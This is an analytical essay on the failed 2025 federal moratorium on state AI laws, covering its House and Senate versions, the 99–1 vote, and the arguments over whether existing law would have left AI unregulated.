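# The "regulatory vacuum" objection to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

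## The moratorium, from the House text to the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a moratorium on state artificial intelligence (AI) laws. Critics objected that the moratorium would block state laws but would put no federal rules in their place. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip it from the bill.

The bill was H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax breaks and spending cuts at the center of President Donald Trump's agenda. The moratorium first appeared in text that the House Energy and Commerce Committee released on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Its supporters wanted relief from what they called a patchwork of differing state AI laws that one company must obey at once. *Senate pulls AI regulatory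 ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that month that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents predicted a regulatory vacuum, in which states could not enforce their AI laws and no federal standard (binding national rules on what AI developers or users must do) replaced them.

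Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict. When Congress preempts state law, it usually sets a federal rule that imposes duties of its own. Congress can make that rule a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, uses the Clean Air Act as its model of a federal minimum that states can exceed in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. California used authority the act preserved for it to set stricter vehicle emission rules, and more than a dozen states followed. The center contrasts this with a measure that pauses state authority and requires no federal standard in exchange. This contrast is slightly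 too neat, because a moratorium enacted by Congress is itself a form of preemption, and Congress has displaced state law before without writing a substitute. Supporters often pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states from taxing internet access. The center points out that the tax law covered one well-defined activity, whereas the AI moratorium would have reached employment, health care, housing and elections together.

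### The House text

H.R. 1 passed the House on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. No Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against it (House Republican Cloakroom, 2025). The Cloakroom lists the vote under the legislative day of 21 May.

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the text that the U.S. House of Representatives sent to the Senate. The rest of the section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The moratorium would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing their own laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The bar would have lasted ten years from enactment and covered existing laws as well as new ones. Under this wording, legislatures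 could still have passed AI laws during that time, though some accounts, including the Center for American Progress's, say the moratorium banned that too.

Much of the argument over scope came from the definitions, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces in full. An AI system was any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that ran wholly or partly on AI. An automated decision system was a computational process whose "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, would "materially influence or replace human decision making". The process could derive from machine learning, AI, statistical modeling or data analytics. A lender's scoring formula that used conventional statistics and no AI would therefore seem to qualify.

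Subsection (c) also contained a list of exceptions. A state could still enforce a law that met the following conditions, which the drafters joined with the word "and":

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to remove legal impediments to AI, to facilitate its deployment or operation, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so as to ease its adoption.
- The law imposed no substantive requirement on AI, whether of design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation or anything else, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
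- The law imposed no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable and cost-based and treated AI like other systems that do comparable work.

A separate exception, standing on its own, covered any provision of state law to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty.

Section 43201 imposed no duty on AI developers, put no federal agency in charge of overseeing AI companies, and set no deadline for Congress to write rules. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) calls the provision "barren of substitute oversight", which is an accurate description of the text.

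### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The Senate could not simply take up the House language because Republican leaders had chosen to pass the bill through reconciliation. This procedure allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most legislation needs in practice, and Republicans held 53 seats. However, the Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" non-budgetary matter out of reconciliation bills. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator may raise a point of order against a provision, the presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, and waiving an adverse ruling takes 60 votes. A bare prohibition on state enforcement neither spends nor raises federal money, so it is an obvious target for a point of order.

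Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the federal government pays states to extend internet service. The committee's plan added $500 million to the program, made AI infrastructure eligible for support, and required states to observe a "temporary pause" on their AI laws. A promise not to enforce those laws could then count as a condition of a federal payment.

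Accounts of the first Senate draft differ. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, describes it as a condition of eligibility for additional BEAD money and reports that the parliamentarian found Cruz's proposal compliant. The Center for American Progress says that the first draft mentioned BEAD only in passing and would have bound every state whether or not it took the funds, and that Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to BEAD after the parliamentarian raised concerns. It also says that the Senate version dropped the House's exception for criminal penalties.

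The amount a state stood to lose was also in dispute. The new appropriation was $500 million, or $10 million per state if divided evenly among the fifty states, which a state could afford to refuse. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, treated the whole program as at stake, accusing the drafters of holding "$42 billion in BEAD funding hostage" in her statement in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Divided the same way, that sum comes to roughly $850 million per state.

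Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, agreed with Cantwell on the law. They concluded that the plain text would affect all $42.45 billion, while allowing that a court might read it otherwise. In the last version of the language, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), the pause bound only states that received some of the new $500 million. But if such a state broke the pause, the Commerce Department could cancel "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity", a phrase not limited to the new money. On this wording, a state that declined its share of the $500 million would have kept both its AI laws and its earlier grant. The larger figure therefore applies only to states that accepted, because taking even a small share would have put their earlier grants at risk.

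Arnold and Bullock found a second difficulty. The pause was written as a prohibition (no covered state "may enforce" its AI laws), and the drafters had not made loss of funding the only remedy. A company expecting a state to sue it could have asked a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, or waited for the suit and raised the moratorium as a defense. Courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. If that reading is right, the condition would have worked much like the House ban in any state that took the money.

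### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Some Republicans joined Democrats in opposing the provision. Forty state attorneys general objected, and on 27 June seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking them to remove it. The governors praised the rest of the bill and shared the aim of beating China in AI. But they pointed out that states had already acted. Arkansas, for example, had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. The governors objected that the provision would suspend this work for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They were right that the federal rules did not exist, but they overstated the provision's reach when they wrote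 that it would end state regulation of AI "in any way", since the exceptions left some state law standing.

Bill Lee of Tennessee was among the signatories. His state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had planned an amendment to strike the moratorium. On 29 June she dropped that plan and reached a deal with Cruz. Axios (2025) reported that the deal cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on a person's name, image and likeness. Blackburn said at the time that she wanted to avoid undoing "the progress states like Tennessee have made".

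The amendment's text was more qualified than the announcement. States could keep enforcing several kinds of generally applicable law, including the common law and laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity. But each had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called this condition a loophole that would leave even the ELVIS Act under the moratorium. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* quotes Cantwell as saying the amendment "does nothing to protect kids or consumers".

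Blackburn abandoned the agreement less than 24 hours after making it, saying in a statement carried by Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), published by her Senate office, gives her broader reason, which was that until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from standing in the gap". On the Senate floor she listed measures Congress had failed to pass, including an online privacy law and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and said the states were the ones that had acted.

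Blackburn's version of the vacuum objection was that the moratorium would remove the state rules before the federal ones existed. She did not defend state authority for its own sake, and the laws she wanted from Congress would themselves override state law.

### The vote

Cruz took the floor shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, late in an all-night session of votes on amendments. He told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily", that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, and that outside interests had blocked it. He named China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten among them but, as Brown and O'Brien noted, left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the moratorium. He then withdrew the compromise and, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this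 matter", proposed that the Senate remove the whole section by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions.

The Senate held a recorded vote at Blackburn's request. The amendment she and Cantwell had drafted contained one instruction, "Strike section 40012", which was the moratorium section of the Senate bill. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined them as sponsors, according to Inside Privacy. The floor log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025) shows voting under way at 4:09 a.m. and a result of 99–1 at 4:24. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, 51–50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

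The 99–1 count is too weak a basis for Hung's reading of the result as "a clear rejection" of a decade-long moratorium. Cruz voted yes minutes after praising a five-year version. That version had been withdrawn, so a yes vote removed only the ten-year text. The Markup (2025) points out that, with Democrats united, a handful of Republican dissenters had already settled the outcome. Four were enough to make 51, and Andrews counts four Republican senators who had openly opposed the provision from the start. Once the deal had collapsed, a supporter of the moratorium gained nothing by voting to keep it.

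Republicans who cared mainly about the tax bill had another reason to drop the provision. The amended package had to return to the House, which had passed the original by one vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members threatening to vote no if the AI language stayed in. Even Tillis's lone vote is hard to interpret, since he also opposed the bill as a whole. The Center for American Progress, which had reason to claim a landslide, concedes that the moratorium failed because of its drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into reconciliation, not because nearly all senators oppose a ban on state AI laws.

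With the compromise gone, only one senator was willing to vote to keep the ten-year text. Senators' stated reasons for opposing it were mixed. Blackburn cited the lack of federal law. The Markup reports that Republican dissenters also raised deepfakes, threats to jobs and states' rights. A senator concerned mainly with states' rights would also have had reason to oppose a strict federal ceiling, even with complete national rules in place.

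## The objection that AI would be left without rules

Blackburn's complaint that the state rules would go before the federal ones arrived was one version of a common argument. Attorneys general, state legislators, Democrats in Congress and AI safety groups all made it in May and June 2025. Few of them set it out step by step, but most of their letters and statements rest on four premises:

1. The moratorium would stop states from enforcing their AI laws.
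2. The bill put no federal standard in place of those laws.
3. Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.
4. The law that remained would not cover the harms AI causes.

The critics concluded that AI would go ungoverned, possibly for ten years. But they used "ungoverned" in at least three senses, sometimes within a single letter.

The mildest claim was that there would be no AI-specific rules in force, meaning laws that impose duties specifically on AI or automated decisions. This would be true from the day of enactment if states could not enforce such laws and Congress had not written any. Congress would determine how long it remained true, and the harm would depend on how well older laws addressed the risks of AI.

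Some critics made the much stronger claim that AI companies would face no enforceable rules at all. This claim requires all four premises, including an extreme version of the one about remaining law. Consumer protection, civil rights and tort law (the law under which people sue for injuries) would have to cover almost none of AI's harms, or the moratorium would have to block those laws too.

Others feared that no state would be free to respond to harms that appeared during the ten years. That worry assumes that Congress would act slowly and that older law would fit the new harms badly. It does not strictly depend on the bill lacking federal rules, since federal rules that states could not exceed would cause the same problem if Congress never updated them.

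### The blocked laws and the missing standard

The House text would have blocked enforcement of most AI-specific state laws, as critics said. It exempted criminal penalties and state laws that made AI easier to deploy. In *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress quoted the drafters' description of these pro-deployment laws as if it stated the moratorium's purpose. But supporters did not dispute the moratorium's main effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business associations told Senate leaders that they wanted a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state and local "AI-specific regulations".

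The Senate version fits the first premise less well, because a state could have kept its AI laws by declining the new broadband money. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called this an "impossible choice" between protecting residents and giving them broadband, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Haykel (2025) thought that the House and Senate approaches could have similar practical effects on existing state laws, in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a white paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation. That seems plausible for a state that badly needed the money, but doubtful for California, which had more AI law to lose than most states and could have done without the funding.

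The Chamber's letter complains that companies build one national product to comply with the rules of the states that regulate, so those rules affect even states without AI laws. If that is true, the rules of a single large state that refused the money would still have had effects well beyond its borders, which further weakens the critics' objection.

The claim that the bill contained no federal standard holds up much better. Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that lobbied for the moratorium, described it to the Senate as "a vital step toward" a national framework, which concedes that the framework did not yet exist. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead praised the bill for creating a national standard by ending the chaos of different state laws, according to MLex's *Lutnick's remarks show reconciliation bill's 'true intention' for AI* (2025). Cantwell replied that the remark "exposed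 the true intention" behind the Senate language. Lutnick was wrong about the text, which would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws without setting a federal standard.

However, Congress had just passed one AI-related law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The law addressed only that harm and was unrelated to the moratorium.

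### A gap that federal rules could fill

Forty attorneys general from both parties, three of them from outside the fifty states, wrote first, on 16 May. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprints a passage in which they called the likely effect "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". They also objected that the bill proposed no regulatory scheme to replace the laws it would block.

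Haykel's paper, published three weeks later, is the most careful statement of this complaint and uses the phrase "regulatory vacuum". Haykel took a sample of enacted state laws and estimated how likely the moratorium was to void each one. Haykel thought it would likely void an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and a Utah law that requires businesses to disclose generative AI to consumers in some circumstances. It might also void a Texas privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of automated profiling. Haykel allowed that a court might spare laws that regulate AI only incidentally, but thought this would conflict with the plain wording. California's and New Hampshire's rules for their own agencies' use of AI would probably have survived, since they did not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. These are an opponent's predictions about a text that no court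 ever interpreted, but they suggest that the moratorium would have left some state AI rules in place.

The Center for American Progress made the same complaint in broader terms, objecting to a bill without "any baseline federal legislation to fill the vacuum". But Conner also argued that industry had exaggerated the patchwork of state laws, which weakens the complaint. He pointed out that one tracker of broad state laws on private companies' use of AI listed only five, and that Colorado's, which industry attacked most fiercely, would not fully take effect until February 2026. Most of the other AI laws states had enacted were, in his account, relatively minor or ones that AI companies would support. If so, blocking the state laws would have left most companies with about as many AI-specific duties as they already had.

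The attorneys general gave a much larger figure, "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", and Cantwell said that 24 states had adopted AI legislation, according to The Spokesman-Review (2025). These figures do not contradict Conner's, because they include narrow laws and, in the attorneys general's case, bills that might never pass. Together, the figures suggest that the moratorium would have deprived the public mainly of rules about to take effect or still to be written, rather than broad rules already in effect.

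Someone who objects only to the missing federal rules should accept preemption once those rules exist, and several critics were willing to. Haykel wrote that preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could spare smaller firms high compliance costs. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw room to debate preempting "a targeted set of state AI laws" alongside a federal framework but said that this bill offered nothing on federal governance. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general and a lead signer of the May letter, wanted Congress to set "clear, enforceable guardrails" and let state attorneys general enforce them.

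Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, took a similar position in a New York Times essay that June. He argued that without a clear plan for a federal response, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Quartz reported that he preferred a federal transparency standard, to be written by Congress and the White House together. Because Amodei ran one of the companies that AI laws would bind, his essay is evidence against the idea that the whole industry wanted the pause. He also thought ten years was far too long for a technology that could "change the world, fundamentally, within two years" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), an objection that would apply to any long freeze.

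### Harms that nobody had seen yet

State legislators worried most about the length of the freeze. On 3 June a group of them wrote to Congress that it was "critical that state policymakers maintain the ability to respond" over the next decade. The Transparency Coalition, which helped organize the letter, quotes it at length in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The organizers counted 260 signers from all fifty states: 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent.

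The attorneys general had raised the same worry in May, predicting that further problems would arise, "many unforeseeable today". Encode, an AI safety group that helped organize the legislators' letter, gave the example of deepfake pornography. It told the Senate Commerce Committee in a statement that a few years earlier nobody had imagined such material flooding communities, and that victims would still be exposed if states had not acted. The example is good evidence that states can move early, but weaker evidence that Congress never follows, because this was the one AI harm on which Congress had just legislated.

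Critics cited other evidence that Congress is slow. Conner noted that the Congress of 2023–24 passed no AI bills, despite working groups in both chambers. The legislators pointed to long federal inaction on privacy and social media. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports says Congress has "long abdicated its responsibility" to legislate on emerging consumer harms, and objects that the bill would now stop the states from legislating on them too.

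Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further and argued that the moratorium would make Congress even slower to act. She spoke at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 May, a week after the full committee had approved the measure. In *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, Trahan (2025) granted that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but she called the ban "another disincentive for us to act urgently, or in time". As evidence, she cited a bipartisan privacy bill that the full committee had drafted. By her account, Republican leaders killed it after large technology companies lobbied against it. The hearing transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), also records Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, calling the ten-year period "reckless" and saying that Congress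 should allow "zero time".

Senator Ed Markey promised on 3 June to raise a point of order against any moratorium in the budget bill, according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). He had already predicted a "Dark Age" for children, marginalized communities and the environment. That prediction shows how bad he expected the result to be, but little about which laws would be missing.

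Many of the people making these arguments were Republicans. Among the legislators, Republicans outnumbered Democrats by one, and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, was one of the two lead signers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the measure would override state efforts against large technology companies "with no federal safeguards to replace them". On 18 June Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined his Democratic counterpart from Washington State, Nick Brown, at a press conference with Blackburn and Cantwell. Some Republicans also had a separate objection that a federal standard would not have resolved. Guffey asked whether it was constitutional to take away states' right to protect their own citizens.

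In 2025, critics who wanted Congress to write the rules and critics who wanted states to stay free to write their own both opposed the moratorium. A year later they were on different sides. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt certain state AI laws for three years. A group of 203 legislators from 42 states objected, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they complain that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" at a time of rapid technological change.

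### No rules at all

The Washington State Attorney General's Office, announcing the letter of 16 May, warned that the moratorium would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". This cannot be literally true, because the moratorium bound only states and their subdivisions and did not change federal law. A civil society letter on the website of Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, called the measure a "total immunity provision" and argued that a company could deliberately design an algorithm that causes foreseeable harm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Trahan likewise spoke of "blanket immunity".

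The claim that the moratorium would leave AI without rules depends on a broad reading of its text. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, gave such a reading in its statement to the Senate Commerce Committee. It argued that the wording would block any state law that touched an AI system, including laws that allow civil suits over fraud, wrongful death and serious injuries to children. That reading is hard to reconcile with the House text's exception for generally applicable laws, although the limits of that exception were open to dispute.

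The Blackburn–Cruz compromise protected more kinds of state law by name, but its test of "undue or disproportionate burden" gave more support to the claim that AI would be left without rules. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, a coalition of more than 130 organizations replied that many of these laws burden AI systems by design, because legislatures had passed them to address problems that algorithms created. The coalition expected companies to use the vague test to challenge nearly any state law in court, including in cases already under way. Cantwell called the amendment a "brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation". "Shield" is more accurate than "immunity", because a company would still have had to persuade a judge.

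The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. In its *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), chief government affairs officer Jason Van Beek says that under the moratorium a nail salon in Washington "would have more rules to follow than the AI companies". The comparison is fair if it refers to rules written for one industry, such as a salon's licensing requirements, but it leaves out the employment, tax and consumer laws that apply to AI companies as they do to any other business.

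In late June, a group of parents whose children had died as a result of online harms appealed for the moratorium's removal. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the maker of an AI chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter to lawmakers that month, quoted by Brown and O'Brien, she wrote that "in the absence of federal action", the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability". Her claim about accountability depends largely on whether parents could still have brought suits like hers. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the May hearing, had told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in his opening remarks that AI "is already regulated by longstanding laws that protect consumers".

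## The reply that existing law already governs AI

Bilirakis gave the supporters' main answer to the critics' fourth premise, that the law left in force would not cover the harms AI causes. At the same hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law and other consumer protections could already deal with AI-related harms. Democrats had taken similar positions. Federal regulators under President Biden affirmed in 2023 that their existing powers extended to automated systems, and the Massachusetts attorney general had said that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws applied to AI "just as they would in any other context".

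In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) added to the list product liability, under which people can sue the maker of a defective product, and the common law, the judge-made rules that cover negligence and fraud. Federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would also have kept their powers. They concluded that there would be "no regulatory vacuum for core protections", by which they meant privacy and cybersecurity.

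The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* makes the claim without that qualification. It argues that most supposedly AI-specific harms are familiar wrongs committed with a new tool, such as discrimination through biased hiring software or fraud that uses AI. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* gives a scholarly version of the argument, in which general rules adapt case by case while statutes written for one technology become outdated and entrench the largest companies.

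The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives two examples of general law governing AI. In 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded its members that its existing rules covered their use of AI and added no new ones. Courts have also punished lawyers under ordinary standards of professional conduct for filing briefs with citations that AI had invented. General law worked in both cases, but brokers and lawyers already answer to bodies that can discipline them, while AI developers have no equivalent supervisor.

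Even some opponents of the moratorium accepted part of the argument. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected comments from specialists on both sides. Jake Karr of New York University's law school called the moratorium "a bad law", but wrote that older consumer protection, privacy and tort law had brought some success against the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the chatbot company Character.AI. Laws aimed at particular technologies, by contrast, were in his view often open to constitutional attack.

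### Liability after a harm and duties before it

General law mainly imposes liability after harm occurs. To win damages for negligence, an injured person must show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Lawmakers do not have to predict which products will be dangerous, and companies with harmless products bear little cost. The International Center for Law & Economics prefers this approach because it leaves companies free to experiment.

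A law can instead impose duties before any harm occurs. A company might have to assess its system for bias, tell people that it is using AI, or publish its safety plans. A regulator can then penalize a company that fails to do so, even if nobody has been hurt. Some general laws also impose duties in advance, such as state laws that require reasonable data security, so the division is not strict.

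Liability prevents some harm because companies that expect to pay for injuries have a reason to avoid causing them. This deterrent is weaker if victims cannot find out what happened to them or if the company could not afford the damages. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the hearing that lawsuits are slow and costly and that some harms "can't be remedied after the fact". Her example was Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III. Kak also argued that if general rules worked, companies would not be releasing so many chatbots that exploit children. This is weaker evidence, because lawsuits over such products had had little time to deter anyone.

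Not all supporters claimed that existing law was complete. Two days before the hearing, Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, praised the act in his opening statement as a narrow law written "to fill a gap that has been identified in existing law". The act counts against both the claim that there were no federal rules on AI and the claim that general law was enough.

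The International Center for Law & Economics says the challenge is to enforce existing laws. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked in his statement who would enforce even a new federal AI law, given that the administration was dismissing technical experts and weakening independent commissions. His question applies equally to the older federal laws the reply relies on.

### What the House text spared

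The reply also depends on the moratorium leaving general state law in force. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of new technology, thought it was easy to tell which laws the moratorium would block. In the comments that Hendrix collected, he said the test was whether a law singles out AI, though he allowed for "some edge cases". At the hearing, Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House's AI task force, told anyone who thought the moratorium circumvented consumer protection law to "read the freaking bill". He said states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including laws on fraud and deceptive business practices.

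That test does not appear in the US House of Representatives' *HR 1*. The bill uses the phrase "generally applicable law" only within one of its conditions, and a law had to meet all of them. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out that the word "and" joined the conditions. Read literally, the bill would have exempted a state civil rights law only if the law treated AI like comparable technology and also had the primary purpose and effect of easing AI's adoption. No ordinary civil rights or tort law has that purpose.

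Venzke also argued that these laws would have needed the exception. Regulating something means controlling it by rules, which does not require singling it out. A speed limit, for example, regulates both trucks and bicycles. He noted that the House had revised other parts of the moratorium but left the "and" in place, which suggested to him that the word might be deliberate.

Under his reading, however, the clause about general laws would have had almost no effect, because a law whose main purpose is to promote AI is rarely a law of general application. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. Frazier and Thierer add that courts often presume Congress did not mean to displace traditional state powers unless it clearly said so, although lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies to an express ban. A court would probably have spared ordinary civil rights and tort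 law, but only by departing from the most literal reading of the bill.

Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports raised a different problem with the requirement that a general law apply in the same manner to non-AI systems with "comparable functions". Much of AI's appeal, he argued, is that it does things no earlier system could, such as producing realistic deepfakes or automatically screening thousands of job applicants. If nothing comparable exists, it is unclear how a state could show that it treats AI equally.

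The bill's definitions made this harder. They covered automated decision systems built on ordinary statistics, so the comparison had to be with something that was neither AI nor statistical software. For a program that ranks job applicants, there is little to compare it with except a checklist scored by hand. Frazier and Thierer seem to have missed this when they advised states to write neutral laws. They suggested stronger anti-discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending", but the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name.

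### "Undue or disproportionate burden"

The Senate draft largely avoided the problem with "and" by exempting generally applicable laws in their own right. The Blackburn–Cruz amendment then required those laws to avoid an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The amendment listed several kinds of protected law, ending with the common law, and a comma separated this list from the burden test. On the night the text appeared, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group. They took the comma as a strong sign that the test applied to every item on the list.

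On that reading, the amendment would probably have failed to protect the laws Blackburn had bargained for. The burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, and Arnold and Bullock thought a court could well find it disproportionate. They also thought facial recognition and data protection laws might lose the exemption they had under the earlier draft. Companies would have had good reason to challenge all these laws in court.

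The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defends the text as clarifying "what was already true". It predicts the opposite abuse, that states will stretch the exception for general laws to "push through many laws that still regulate AI without calling it such". Both predictions are plausible, because companies and states can each exploit a vague exception.

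The meaning of the central phrase, "generally applicable," was still unclear in December 2025, when Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found "very little agreement among experts" about it. Experts agree that a generally applicable law does not single out AI, but they disagree about whether the phrase covers a law that responds to AI without mentioning it, or an older law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. Bullock's institute found no court decision that does much to clarify the question.

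Supporters also differ on which laws the moratorium would reach. Obernolte's test was whether a law specifically targets AI. The Cato Institute says the moratorium proposals would reach only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI, but the House text used those words only for laws that promote AI. Cato sensibly recommends that Congress say explicitly that states may update general laws to cover AI, which the House text did not do.

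### Five cases under the House text

Suppose an employer's software ranks Black applicants below equally qualified white ones. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in hiring, and the moratorium would not have affected it. State bans on job discrimination would also have survived on Obernolte's reading, though perhaps not on Venzke's. Illinois's AI-specific rules were more at risk. Haykel expected the state's ban on discriminatory AI hiring tools to fall. Illinois also requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before AI evaluates their video interviews. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation rated that law as likely to be blocked too. Losing the notice requirement might have mattered more than losing the ban, because older law already forbids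 the discrimination, but applicants who do not know that software evaluated them have little reason to suspect it.

Colorado's AI Act is the easiest case. The 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The House text would have blocked it and left Colorado to rely on its ordinary discrimination law. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act, came to support a federal moratorium. The act never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked the act's enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, about six weeks before the act was due to start, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

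The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The House definition of an automated decision system also used "materially influence", so the moratorium would almost certainly have blocked the new law too. Colorado's retreat somewhat weakens the case for the moratorium, because the state dropped the duty industry disliked most without Congress forcing it to. But critics of the moratorium who listed the original act among the protections at stake were counting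 a law that never took effect.

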